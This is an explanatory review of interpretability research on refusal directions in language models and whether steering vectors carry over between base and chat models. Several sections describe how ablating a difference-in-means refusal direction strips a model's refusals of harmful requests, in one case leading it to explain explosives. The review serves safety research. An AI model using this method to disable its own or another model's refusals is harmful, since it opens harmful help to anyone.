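# Whether steering vectors and refusal directions carry over from base to instruction-tuned language models

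## Base models, instruction-tuned models and steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) that changes the model's behaviour when researchers add or remove it. Researchers have extracted such vectors for flattery, truthfulness, refusing harmful requests and many other behaviours. Most language models that people talk to are instruction-tuned models, also called chat models. Developers make them by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions and decline some of them. A vector found in a base model may or may not work in the instruction-tuned model made from it, and vice versa.

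Refusal is a good test case because developers rely on the further training to instil it and because refusals are easy to count. The scientific question of whether the two models represent refusal in the same way is separate from the practical question of whether steering with the vector is useful. A vector can carry over perfectly and still be less effective than a well-written sentence in the prompt.

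### From base model to instruction-tuned model

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so it continues whatever text it is given. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) points out that such a model treats an instruction as more text to complete, so it may follow a question with another question, as on an exam sheet.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on instructions paired with good responses. Barolo notes that full SFT updates all the model's parameters. Preference optimisation then teaches the model which of several possible responses people prefer. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict human preferences and adjusts the language model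 to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based checker.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how its smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained from a base model through SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO, followed by a final round of training on a published charter of values. The team released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for each stage. An instruction-tuned model can thus be the product of several stages, and with checkpoints like these researchers can investigate at which stage a direction changed. Base training can also have several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the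 report on another fully open model family, lists three before post-training begins (pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts).

Instruction-tuned models also take their input in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn starts and stops and where the assistant's turn begins. The template can also carry settings, such as the flag in Apertus 1.5 that makes the model reason at length before answering. The template matters when comparing these models with base models, which may never have been trained on those tokens. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked well with the instruction-tuned version's template, whereas the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until they altered the wording. A difference between two models' activations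 can therefore come from the prompt format as well as from the weights.

### Why a direction might survive post-training

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector of some thousands of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Writing h for the vector at one position, a single layer does this:

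h → h + (output of the attention part) + (output of the feed-forward part)

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part (often called the MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts h into probabilities for the next token. Since the layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer adds along a direction stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

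Post-training starts from the base model's weights and normally keeps the same architecture, so the two models' residual streams have the same number of dimensions and begin with the same coordinate system. It therefore makes sense to try a vector from one model in the other. If developers had trained the two models separately from scratch, there would be no reason to expect their coordinates to correspond.

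Some evidence also suggests that post-training mostly adjusts mechanisms the base model already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B gives in to a biasing cue in the prompt. The researchers averaged the residual stream of an SFT checkpoint over prompts without any cue, subtracted the base model's average over the same prompts, and added the difference to the base model. This raised the rate at which the base model gave in from 0.18 to 0.87, while a random direction of about the same length left it at 0.18. One constant shift brought out most of the behaviour, which would be hard to explain if the base model had no mechanisms for the shift to act on.

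The other motive is convenience. Many tools for looking inside models are first built on a base model, and rebuilding them for every post-trained version takes time and computing power. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, suggest developing procedures on a base model and applying them to its post-trained version wherever the internal mechanism has survived. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) had already tried this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, one of the early papers on steering, where they used vectors from the Llama 2 base model in Llama 2 Chat.

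### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The usual way to obtain a steering vector is difference-in-means. For refusal, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (mean of h on harmful requests) − (mean of h on harmless requests)

Averaging removes what is peculiar to single requests and keeps everything that separates the two sets. If the harmful requests are also longer or blunter than the harmless ones, r will partly represent length and bluntness.

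Researchers then intervene on the model in one of two ways. Addition pushes every activation by the same amount:

h → h + αr

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along r:

h → h − r̂r̂ᵀh

The symbol r̂ stands for r scaled to length 1, and r̂ᵀh is a single number, the amount of h that points along r.

For a two-dimensional example, let r = (3, 4) and h = (5, 5). The length of r is √(9 + 16) = 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) from h and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r because 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. Addition with α = −1 gives (5, 5) − (3, 4) = (2, 1), which still has a component of 2 along r. Because addition shifts every activation by the same amount, it can remove too little or too much, whereas ablation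 removes exactly the component each activation has along r.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = aᵀb / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the example, r and h have a cosine of 35 / (5 × 7.07), or about 0.99, which drops to 0 after ablation. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance.

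Refusal vectors with low cosine similarity can evidently work through much the same connections inside a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built refusal vectors for the same model by three methods, one of them difference-in-means. The vectors had pairwise cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90%, and one vector's set could stand in for another's. The comparison stayed within one model at a time, so it does not settle what a low cosine between a base model's vector and its chat model's vector means. It does show that a low cosine alone is not enough to conclude that two vectors work differently.

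### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made refusal the standard case with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 openly available chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors between harmful and harmless requests and picked the one with the clearest effect on refusal as the model's refusal direction.

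They tested the direction in two ways. In one, they added it while the model read 100 harmless instructions. The models, which normally follow such instructions, began to refuse. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. Adding a direction in this way tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, because the usual cause, in this case a harmful request, is absent.

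The other test used ablation, which shows whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour by preventing the model from representing it. Removing the direction steeply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions that the models normally almost always refuse. To check that ablation had not merely broken the models, Arditi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on the general-knowledge test MMLU with the direction removed and 79.9 with it in place. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, so the direction is largely but not completely separate from the models' other behaviour.

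Neither test is conclusive alone. Adding a large enough vector can produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, so a random vector of equal length is a useful control. Ablation can miss a real cause if the model can produce the same result another way. A direction that passes both tests is a much better candidate for part of the mechanism, and the refusal direction passed both in all 13 models. It is now less clear that refusal has a single direction. *Genesis Steering* (2026) cites later work that finds several, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) splits refusal into a common direction and parts specific to each type of refusal.

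The direction's effects are more certain than its meaning. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the post that previewed the paper, the team says that it uses the name "refusal direction" for convenience and that the vector may encode something like "harm" or "danger". This matters for transfer because a base model has been trained on a lot of text about harm and danger, whether or not it has learned to refuse anything.

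A footnote in the same post calls refusal "a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning, rather than pre-training". This assumption is slightly at odds with the remark just before it, that fine-tuning seems to refine existing circuits more than it creates new ones, which raises the question of what refusal was built from. Kissane and colleagues quote the footnote to dispute it, having found base models that already refuse some harmful requests.

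### Sparse autoencoders

Difference-in-means requires someone to choose the contrast in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find directions without one. An SAE is a small, separate network that learns to approximate each of the language model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where nearly all the coefficients f are zero for any given activation. Researchers call the dictionary entries features. Many features correspond to something a person can name, and any feature can serve as a steering vector. Training an SAE takes far more computation than subtracting two averages, which makes it very attractive to train one on a base model and reuse it on the chat model. Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and others showing that SAEs from a base model could reconstruct an instruction-tuned model's activations.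 Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features have kept their meaning or their effect on behaviour.

### Measuring transfer

Forward transfer means using a vector from the base model in the instruction-tuned model, and backward transfer is the reverse. In both cases, the fair comparison is with the native vector, which researchers extract by the same method from the model they are steering. If a base model's vector has little effect in a chat model, that suggests poor transfer only if the chat model's own vector has a large effect.

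Normalised gain puts that comparison into one number:

normalised gain = (result with transferred vector − unsteered result) / (result with native vector − unsteered result)

Suppose a chat model refuses 40% of some set of requests unsteered, 90% with its native vector and 45% with the base model's vector. The normalised gain is the increase from the transferred vector divided by the increase from the native one, which is 5/50, or 0.1. Dividing 45 by 90 would overstate the transfer, because both figures include the 40% that the model refuses without steering. The formula also works for ablation, where both differences are negative and the signs cancel. A gain of 1 means that the transferred vector matches the native one, 0 means that it has no effect, and a negative value means that it has the opposite effect to the native one. When the native vector has almost no effect, the denominator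 is close to zero and the result is meaningless.

Du and colleagues use a related measure in their experiments on truthfulness. It also starts with the change from the unsteered model, but divides it by the largest possible change instead of the native vector's change, so it measures how strong an effect is in absolute terms. Normalised gain measures only the transferred vector's effect relative to the native vector's, so it can be 1 even when both vectors are weak.

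Addition and ablation need separate gains because they respond differently to a partial match. If the base model's direction and the chat model's native direction have a cosine of 0.5, adding the base direction at unit length moves an activation half a unit along the native one. Doubling α makes up the shortfall but also pushes the activation further in irrelevant directions. Ablation has no equivalent coefficient to increase. If an activation's refusal signal lies along the native direction, removing the base direction takes away only a quarter of the signal (the square of the cosine) and leaves three quarters. Geometry alone can therefore make the same imperfect vector induce refusal in a chat model when added but fail to remove it when ablated.

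## Measuring whether a base model refuses

Arditi and colleagues' two tests, ablating the refusal direction and adding it, both work in a base model only if that model already refuses some harmful requests. Ablation shows its effect by lowering the refusal rate, so it can't show one in a model that never refuses. Addition might still make such a model refuse, but possibly through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Researchers therefore need to measure the base model's refusal rate first, which is hard to do.

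### Refusal rates so far

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues tested three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and a chat version of each on 100 harmful requests from the public test set JailbreakBench. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The 3% matters because a model that produced these phrases at random would produce them equally often for harmful and harmless requests.

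Other researchers have measured refusal in different base models and in different ways. Du and colleagues sampled 100 requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, and also looked for stock refusal phrases at the start of each response. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used BeaverTails, another set of harmful queries. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) used 60 AdvBench requests and had a second language model, WildGuard, judge whether each response was a refusal.

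| Source | Base model | Harmful requests | What counted as a refusal | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Base LLMs refuse too* | Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 7B | JailbreakBench (100) | Stock opening phrase | 48% on average |
| Du and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench (100) | Stock opening phrase | 21% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | Explicit refusal | 48% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | BeaverTails | Explicit refusal | 35% |
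| Yu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | BeaverTails | Explicit refusal | 16% |
| Labunets | OLMo-2 1B | AdvBench (60) | WildGuard's judgement | Very few |

These figures can't be used to rank the models. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of its requests and the closely related Llama-3.1-8B refused 21%, but they were tested on different sets of requests. With 100 requests, the margin of error on a single model's rate can also be ten percentage points either way.

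A base model may also have a low refusal rate because some of its responses neither refuse nor answer. This may have happened with Mistral's base model. Yu and colleagues switched to the instruction-tuned version for their later experiments because the base model did not reliably follow the instruction format. OLMo-2 1B differs from Llama-3.1-8B in size and training data, and Labunets used a different judge. Any of these differences, or others, could help explain the gap between almost no refusals and 21% on requests from the same list. The requests were suitable for testing refusal, since four later checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, from SFT onwards, refused nearly all of them.

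### How much depends on the prompt

Researchers can measure a chat model's refusal rate in its own template, but for a base model they have to choose a format, and that choice can determine the result. Kissane and colleagues made Gemma 2 9B usable by renaming the second speaker from "model" to "assistant" and putting a colon after each speaker's name. For LLaMA 1, they left out the system prompt that its chat version, Vicuna 7B, normally receives, because they did not want the base model to pick up the assistant's role from it. Du and colleagues wrote a template for each base model to get the best output quality, and for Llama-3.1-8B they just labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant".

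A base model's refusal rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. The clearest demonstration is in a comment that one author added below the post *Base LLMs refuse too*. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with plain user and assistant labels, and it often produced nonsense. With Vicuna's system prompt in front, it refused 100%. That prompt describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it contains no instruction to refuse anything. The comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests under the system prompt, and Pythia may have declined many of those as well.

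One likely reason for the effect is that if someone in a transcript asks an AI assistant how to build a bomb, the assistant could well decline, and a model can predict this without being trained to refuse requests. If the prompt called the second speaker an accomplice, a refusal would be less likely. Kissane and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot.

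### What a phrase count misses and overcounts

Base models also refuse in more varied ways than chat models. LLaMA 1 often gave short, blunt statements where Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Kissane and colleagues call one type "incompetent refusals", in which the model replies that it does not understand the request or cannot carry it out. They often saw these when they steered LLaMA 1 with a vector from its own activations, and Pythia produced some under Vicuna's system prompt without steering.

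A phrase count scores "I'm sorry, I don't know how to do that" the same as "I'm sorry, that would be dangerous". This hardly matters if the goal is only to measure whether the model gives harmful help, but it can matter in a search for a direction that represents refusal on grounds of harm, because the two replies may be different behaviours that share an opening.

The count can also be wrong in more basic ways. It misses refusals worded differently from the phrases on the list, such as "That is illegal and you should not try it", and refusals that come only after the model has repeated the instruction. It wrongly includes responses that open with an apology but then comply. The list that Du and colleagues used contains the openings "I don't" and "I am not", so it would also count "I am not a chemist, but here is how" as a refusal. A base model that drifts into the style of a forum post is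 probably more likely than a chat model to write such a sentence.

Phrase matching works well on models that have learned stock refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) compared phrase matching with WildGuard's judgements and found that the two agreed on 97–99% of responses. However, their models had all been trained with SFT on data that included refusals, so this agreement may not hold for base models.

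A model can fail to comply without refusing, for example by repeating the instruction or writing nonsense. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, Mistral 7B refused only 16% of BeaverTails requests but complied with only 42% of HarmBench requests. Because these are different sets of requests, the figures need not add up to 100%, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many responses were neither refusals nor compliance.

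Yu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the base models that produce refusals. They kept the weights fixed and trained a mask, a set of on-off switches for the outputs of individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. They trained it so that the model would refuse when only the selected neurons were on and comply when only those neurons were off. The final masks selected less than 1% of the neurons. Switching these off cut refusals on HarmBench to below 1% in all three models and raised Llama-3-8B's compliance rate from 48% to 91%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

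This suggests that refusals in base models have identifiable causes and are not just stray phrases, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained the mask to produce these results, which they did not do for the random neurons. With only the selected neurons on, the models refused every BeaverTails request, far more than the intact models did, so the selection may have partly created the behaviour it was meant to find. Separate runs on the same checkpoint also selected quite different neurons, which overlapped by only 26% on average.

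### Where the refusals come from

Kissane and colleagues concluded that models learn to refuse during pretraining. Some readers of the post doubted that the models were base models in the ordinary sense, and commenters offered several rival explanations.

Pretraining data may include chatbot transcripts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people have since posted many of its responses online, including refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later, and many of their base models' refusals closely resemble those of a chat model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out training on other models' outputs for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. The study mainly used davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a relatively clean example of a base model.

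One commenter suspected that developers had deliberately given their "base" models some safety fine-tuning before release. One of the post's authors agreed that Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were pretrained less transparently than LLaMA 1. Developers can also openly make base models more like chat models. The developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, used existing Qwen models to write some of its pretraining text. They also mixed in instruction data, as they had for earlier Qwen models. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text, which may have left fewer examples of anyone answering a harmful request. Such models still learn only by predicting the next token, but much of their training data is not ordinary web text.

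The simplest explanation for a base model's refusals is that people decline requests too. Replies like "sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how" are common online, and a model could learn to produce similar refusals from them even if its training data contained no chatbot text.

LLaMA 1 and Pythia help separate these explanations because their training text predates ChatGPT. All of LLaMA 1's web crawls date from before November 2022, and Kissane and colleagues consider its other sources, such as books and computer code, unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style refusals. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. It cannot have been refusing indiscriminately, because the three base models averaged 3% on harmless requests, so LLaMA 1's rate was at most about 10%. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public dataset, which makes undisclosed tuning implausible. The post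 also says that Qi and colleagues had earlier found that the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose training text ends in September 2022, refuses some requests. A base model can therefore learn to refuse without chatbot transcripts or hidden tuning.

The cause of the refusals in the newer models is less clear. LLaMA 1's refusals differed in style from Vicuna's, and refusal directions carried over less well between those two models than between the newer pairs. This would make sense if the newer base models had learned to refuse like a chatbot from chatbot transcripts. But LLaMA 1 is a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, and pretraining methods have changed in other ways since. Three models are too few to tell these causes apart. A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without chatbot transcripts, and compare the refusals.

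### Changing only the end of pretraining

Lu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on pretraining data. They made six branches from a partly trained copy of OLMo-2 1B that had seen about 49 billion tokens. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from one type of source: general web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. All six branches then went through identical SFT, which included examples of refusals, and identical DPO on general preference data. Lu and colleagues did not vary chatbot transcripts, and they measured refusal only after post-training.

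After SFT, the branches scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. DPO then lowered the refusal rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch but by only 24.0 in the safety-text branch, which had started no higher. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to problems asking for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 in the safety-text branch.

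The effect does not seem to come from memorised phrases, because the writing about norms contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. The order of the data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. During DPO, the branch trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points on AdvBench, while the branch trained on it first lost 12.7.

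Two models can behave alike and still differ in ways that affect their refusals later. OLMo-2 1B's near-zero refusal rate as a base model is therefore poor evidence that it contains nothing related to refusal. Labunets also cautions that the base model may have refusal mechanisms or representations that the tests did not detect.

The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. It kept more of a general tendency to refuse, without becoming better at recognising harm. In a second model, Pythia 1B, the web-text branch again lost more during DPO (25.3 points, against 10.5 for the safety-text branch), though the two had not started level after SFT. The effect also depended on how much training came before. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to an OLMo-2 1B checkpoint that had already seen about 4 trillion, the advantage of the safety text shrank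 from 9.1 points to about 0.5. Safety text added at the end of a fully trained model's training would probably have to be much longer than 500 million tokens to make a noticeable difference.

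## Moving a refusal direction between the two models

Researchers have moved refusal vectors both ways between base and chat models. Vectors from chat models work well in the newer base models, but those from base models mostly fail in chat models, with one clear exception.

### From the chat model to the base model

After counting refusals in three base models, Kissane and colleagues tried to steer the models. They computed a difference-in-means vector from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions in each base model and in its chat version, so they had two vectors to try in each base model. To induce refusals, they added a vector with adjustable strength at every token position, but only at the layer it came from. To suppress refusals, they ablated the vector at every token position and in every layer.

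Adding either vector made the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Without steering, the three base models refused 48% on average. The steered models also refused harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, which they almost never did without steering. The two vectors usually produced slightly different wording but not dramatically different responses.

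In the same two models, ablating either vector removed almost all refusals. This is better evidence than the addition result, because if removing the chat model's direction from a base model's activations stops the base model from refusing, its refusals must already have depended on something along that direction.

Kissane and colleagues inferred that these two base models refuse using the same representation and mechanism as their chat models, and that chat training strengthens this mechanism instead of building a new one. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. Backward transfer shows that the base model responds to the chat model's direction, but a chat model could keep the base model's mechanism and learn another one as well. The team did not report ablating a random direction for comparison. Removing one random dimension out of a thousand or more usually does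 little, but small prompt changes can shift a base model's refusal rate so much that the check would have been worthwhile.

LLaMA 1 7B responded differently to ablation. Adding either vector again produced more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, but ablating either one did not significantly change the base model's refusal rate. Because the base model's own vector also failed, there was no working baseline for judging whether the chat model's vector had transferred. Kissane and colleagues suggested that LLaMA 1 may not refuse through a single direction. They also wondered whether it has a separate direction for "incompetent refusals", which researchers would need different example requests to find. That seems plausible, since contrasting harmful and harmless requests is a poor way to isolate a model's failure to understand.

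The team also reported one forward test, in Vicuna 7B, the chat version of LLaMA 1. Ablating Vicuna's own direction stopped it from refusing, but ablating LLaMA 1's direction did not. They took this as a sign that chat training had changed the refusal mechanism more in this pair than in the two newer ones. But they reported no forward test for Qwen or Gemma, so part of the apparent difference between older and newer models could be a difference between forward and backward transfer, as later results for Gemma suggest.

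### From the base model to the chat model

Du and colleagues ran forward tests on Llama-3.1-8B and two models trained from it. Meta trained one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as its own chat version. The Allen Institute for AI produced the other, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, with supervised fine-tuning alone. The two organisations used different data, and Meta did not build its Instruct model from the SFT model, although Du and colleagues describe the SFT model as an intermediate one.

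For each model, the researchers computed candidate vectors at every layer and token position from 128 harmful AdvBench requests and 128 harmless Alpaca requests, and kept the most effective candidate. They then tested the vectors on 100 requests of each kind, ablating them on the harmful requests and adding them on the harmless ones. Unlike Kissane and colleagues, they added every vector at its original length instead of adjusting its strength. The refusal scores below are the share of responses that began with a stock refusal phrase.

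| Model steered | Vector from | Intervention | Unsteered | Native vector | Transferred vector | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Base | Ablation | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Instruct | SFT | Ablation | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Instruct | Base | Addition | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Instruct | SFT | Addition | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SFT | Base | Ablation | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0 (unreliable) |
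| SFT | Base | Addition | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the Instruct model, the native vector worked almost perfectly both ways, so a transferred vector had plenty of room to show an effect. Ablating the base model's vector lowered the number of refusals by only three in 100:

normalised gain = (0.95 − 0.98) / (0.01 − 0.98) = −0.03 / −0.97 ≈ 0.03

Adding the base model's vector had only slightly more effect, making the instruction-tuned model refuse eight in 100 harmless requests. In one example, the instruction-tuned model refused to explain how to make explosives. Ablating its own refusal direction made it agree enthusiastically, while ablating the base model's direction left the opening of the refusal unchanged.

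The SFT model's vector did much better:

normalised gain = (0.36 − 0.98) / (0.01 − 0.98) = −0.62 / −0.97 ≈ 0.64

When the researchers added the transferred vector, it worked nearly as well as the native one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) also uses normalised gain, but for vectors trained to improve reasoning, on a scale where 0 is the result with no vectors and 1 is the result with the recipient's own vectors.

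The SFT vector worked in the Instruct model, which makes it harder to attribute the base vector's failure there to a general problem with moving vectors between separately trained models. Du and colleagues also moved a truthfulness vector between this base model and its Instruct version with almost no loss, so there is no general barrier between the two.

The base vector's length is not a good explanation either. A short vector would have had a weaker effect when added, because the researchers added vectors at their original length. But ablation also failed, and it first scales the vector to length 1, so the original length makes no difference there. The same vector at the same length also made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

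A more serious doubt is that the base model's vector may not have been a good refusal direction to begin with. In the base model, adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but ablating it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. With 100 requests, a drop of four could easily be chance. There is therefore little evidence that the base model's ordinary refusals depended on the vector, so it is not a strong candidate for removing refusals in other models.

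All three Llama vectors came from layer 11, but the researchers' selection procedure took them from different tokens in the prompt: the fourth-last for the base model, the second-last for the SFT model and the last for the Instruct model. Choosing the best position for each model is reasonable if the aim is to make each vector as effective as possible, but a difference between two vectors may then partly reflect what the models compute at different points in the prompt.

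### Interpreting the SFT results

The base model's vector was far more effective at inducing refusals in the SFT model than in the Instruct model:

normalised gain = (0.85 − 0.01) / (1.00 − 0.01) = 0.84 / 0.99 ≈ 0.85

The base model's refusal direction produced more refusals in the SFT model (85%) than in the base model itself (59%). Du and colleagues call this result abnormal. They suggest that the SFT model may be more inclined to refuse and that DPO may have reduced this inclination in the Instruct model.

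The first part of that suggestion is reasonable, but it weakens the case for transfer. If the SFT model is easy to push into refusing, vectors with no special connection to refusal might also make it refuse. Testing a random vector of equal length would show how much of the 85% comes from the particular direction, but the researchers report no such control. The suggestion about DPO is less convincing. The Instruct model did not come from this SFT model, so DPO is only one of many differences between them. The Instruct model was also easy to push into refusing with the right vector. It refused 98% of harmless requests under the SFT model's vector and all of them under its own.

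The ablation result for the SFT model is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. Removing the base model's direction left the refusal score at 0.99, but removing the SFT model's own direction only lowered it to 0.79. The denominator of the normalised gain is therefore just 20 responses in 100, so each response that changes moves the gain by 0.05. More importantly, the SFT model kept about four-fifths of its refusals without its own best direction, so ablating a single vector from either model is not a good way to stop it from refusing.

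Ablating the SFT model's vector lowered the Instruct model's score by 62 points, about three times the drop in the SFT model. A faulty vector therefore does not explain the smaller drop in the SFT model. That model may have other ways to refuse once this direction is removed, although these experiments do not identify any.

### Qwen and Gemma

In an appendix, Du and colleagues repeated the forward tests on Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two newer pairs that Kissane and colleagues had used for backward transfer. These tests are easier to interpret than the Llama ones for two reasons. Kissane and colleagues had found that each base model's own vector could induce and remove refusals in that model. Du and colleagues also took both vectors in each pair from the same layer and token position, so a difference in position can't explain the results.

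| Chat model | Intervention | Unsteered | Native vector | Base model's vector | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Ablation | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Addition | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ablation | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Addition | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Du and colleagues conclude that neither base model's direction can successfully steer its chat model, and that this confirms the Llama result. Their conclusion is fair for Gemma but wrong for ablation in Qwen, where the base model's vector cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% that remained after ablation with the native vector. The normalised gain is (0.13 − 0.85) / (0.04 − 0.85), or about 0.89, higher than the SFT vector's gain for ablation in Llama's Instruct model. Addition in Qwen was weaker but still had a clear effect.

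The researchers also added the vectors while the models read harmful requests. The native vector and the base model's vector each raised the scores to 1.00 in both chat models. These results are weak evidence of transfer because the models already refused 85% and 98% of the requests, so the scores could rise very little.

In Qwen, ablation also carried over much better than addition, which is odd because a partial match between two directions should usually hurt ablation more. This may be because Qwen's base vector is shorter than its chat vector, which would weaken addition at the original length without affecting ablation. Repeating the addition test at several strengths would check this.

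The refusal score may also make ablation look more effective than it is. Qwen 1.5 0.5B is a very small model, and some of its non-refusals could be nonsense or repeated instructions instead of compliance. The gain of 0.89 in lost refusals may therefore overstate the increase in harmful answers. The same problem affects the native vector's score, so it does not obviously favour the transferred vector.

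The Gemma results are the most informative for comparing the two directions of transfer. Kissane and colleagues used the chat model's vector to both induce and remove refusals in Gemma's base model, while Du and colleagues could do very little in the chat model with the base model's vector. The asymmetry can't be explained just by the teams studying different models. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the teams computed their vectors from different requests and only Kissane and colleagues adjusted how strongly they added the vector. But neither difference obviously explains why ablating the base vector did so little in the chat model, when ablating the chat model's own vector removed every refusal.

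Ablating a base model's refusal direction failed in Gemma's chat model much as it had in Vicuna, which is fine-tuned from LLaMA 1. On forward transfer, Gemma is therefore closer to LLaMA 1 than to Qwen, although Kissane and colleagues had grouped it with Qwen based on backward transfer. Training text that predates ChatGPT can't fully explain failed forward transfer, because Gemma 2 came out well after ChatGPT.

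### How far the directions move

Du and colleagues also compared the Llama vectors directly and found very low cosine similarity between the base model's refusal direction and those of the SFT and Instruct models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether the way developers train a model affects how its refusal direction changes. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways:

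- ordinary SFT
- SFT on examples that include reasoning about whether the request is safe
- ORPO, a form of preference optimisation.

Both kinds of SFT used the same 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them from the safety dataset BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs of better and worse responses, so the team built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it.

In all three model families, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma, for example, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only slowly, from 0.8 to 0.72 by the late layers.

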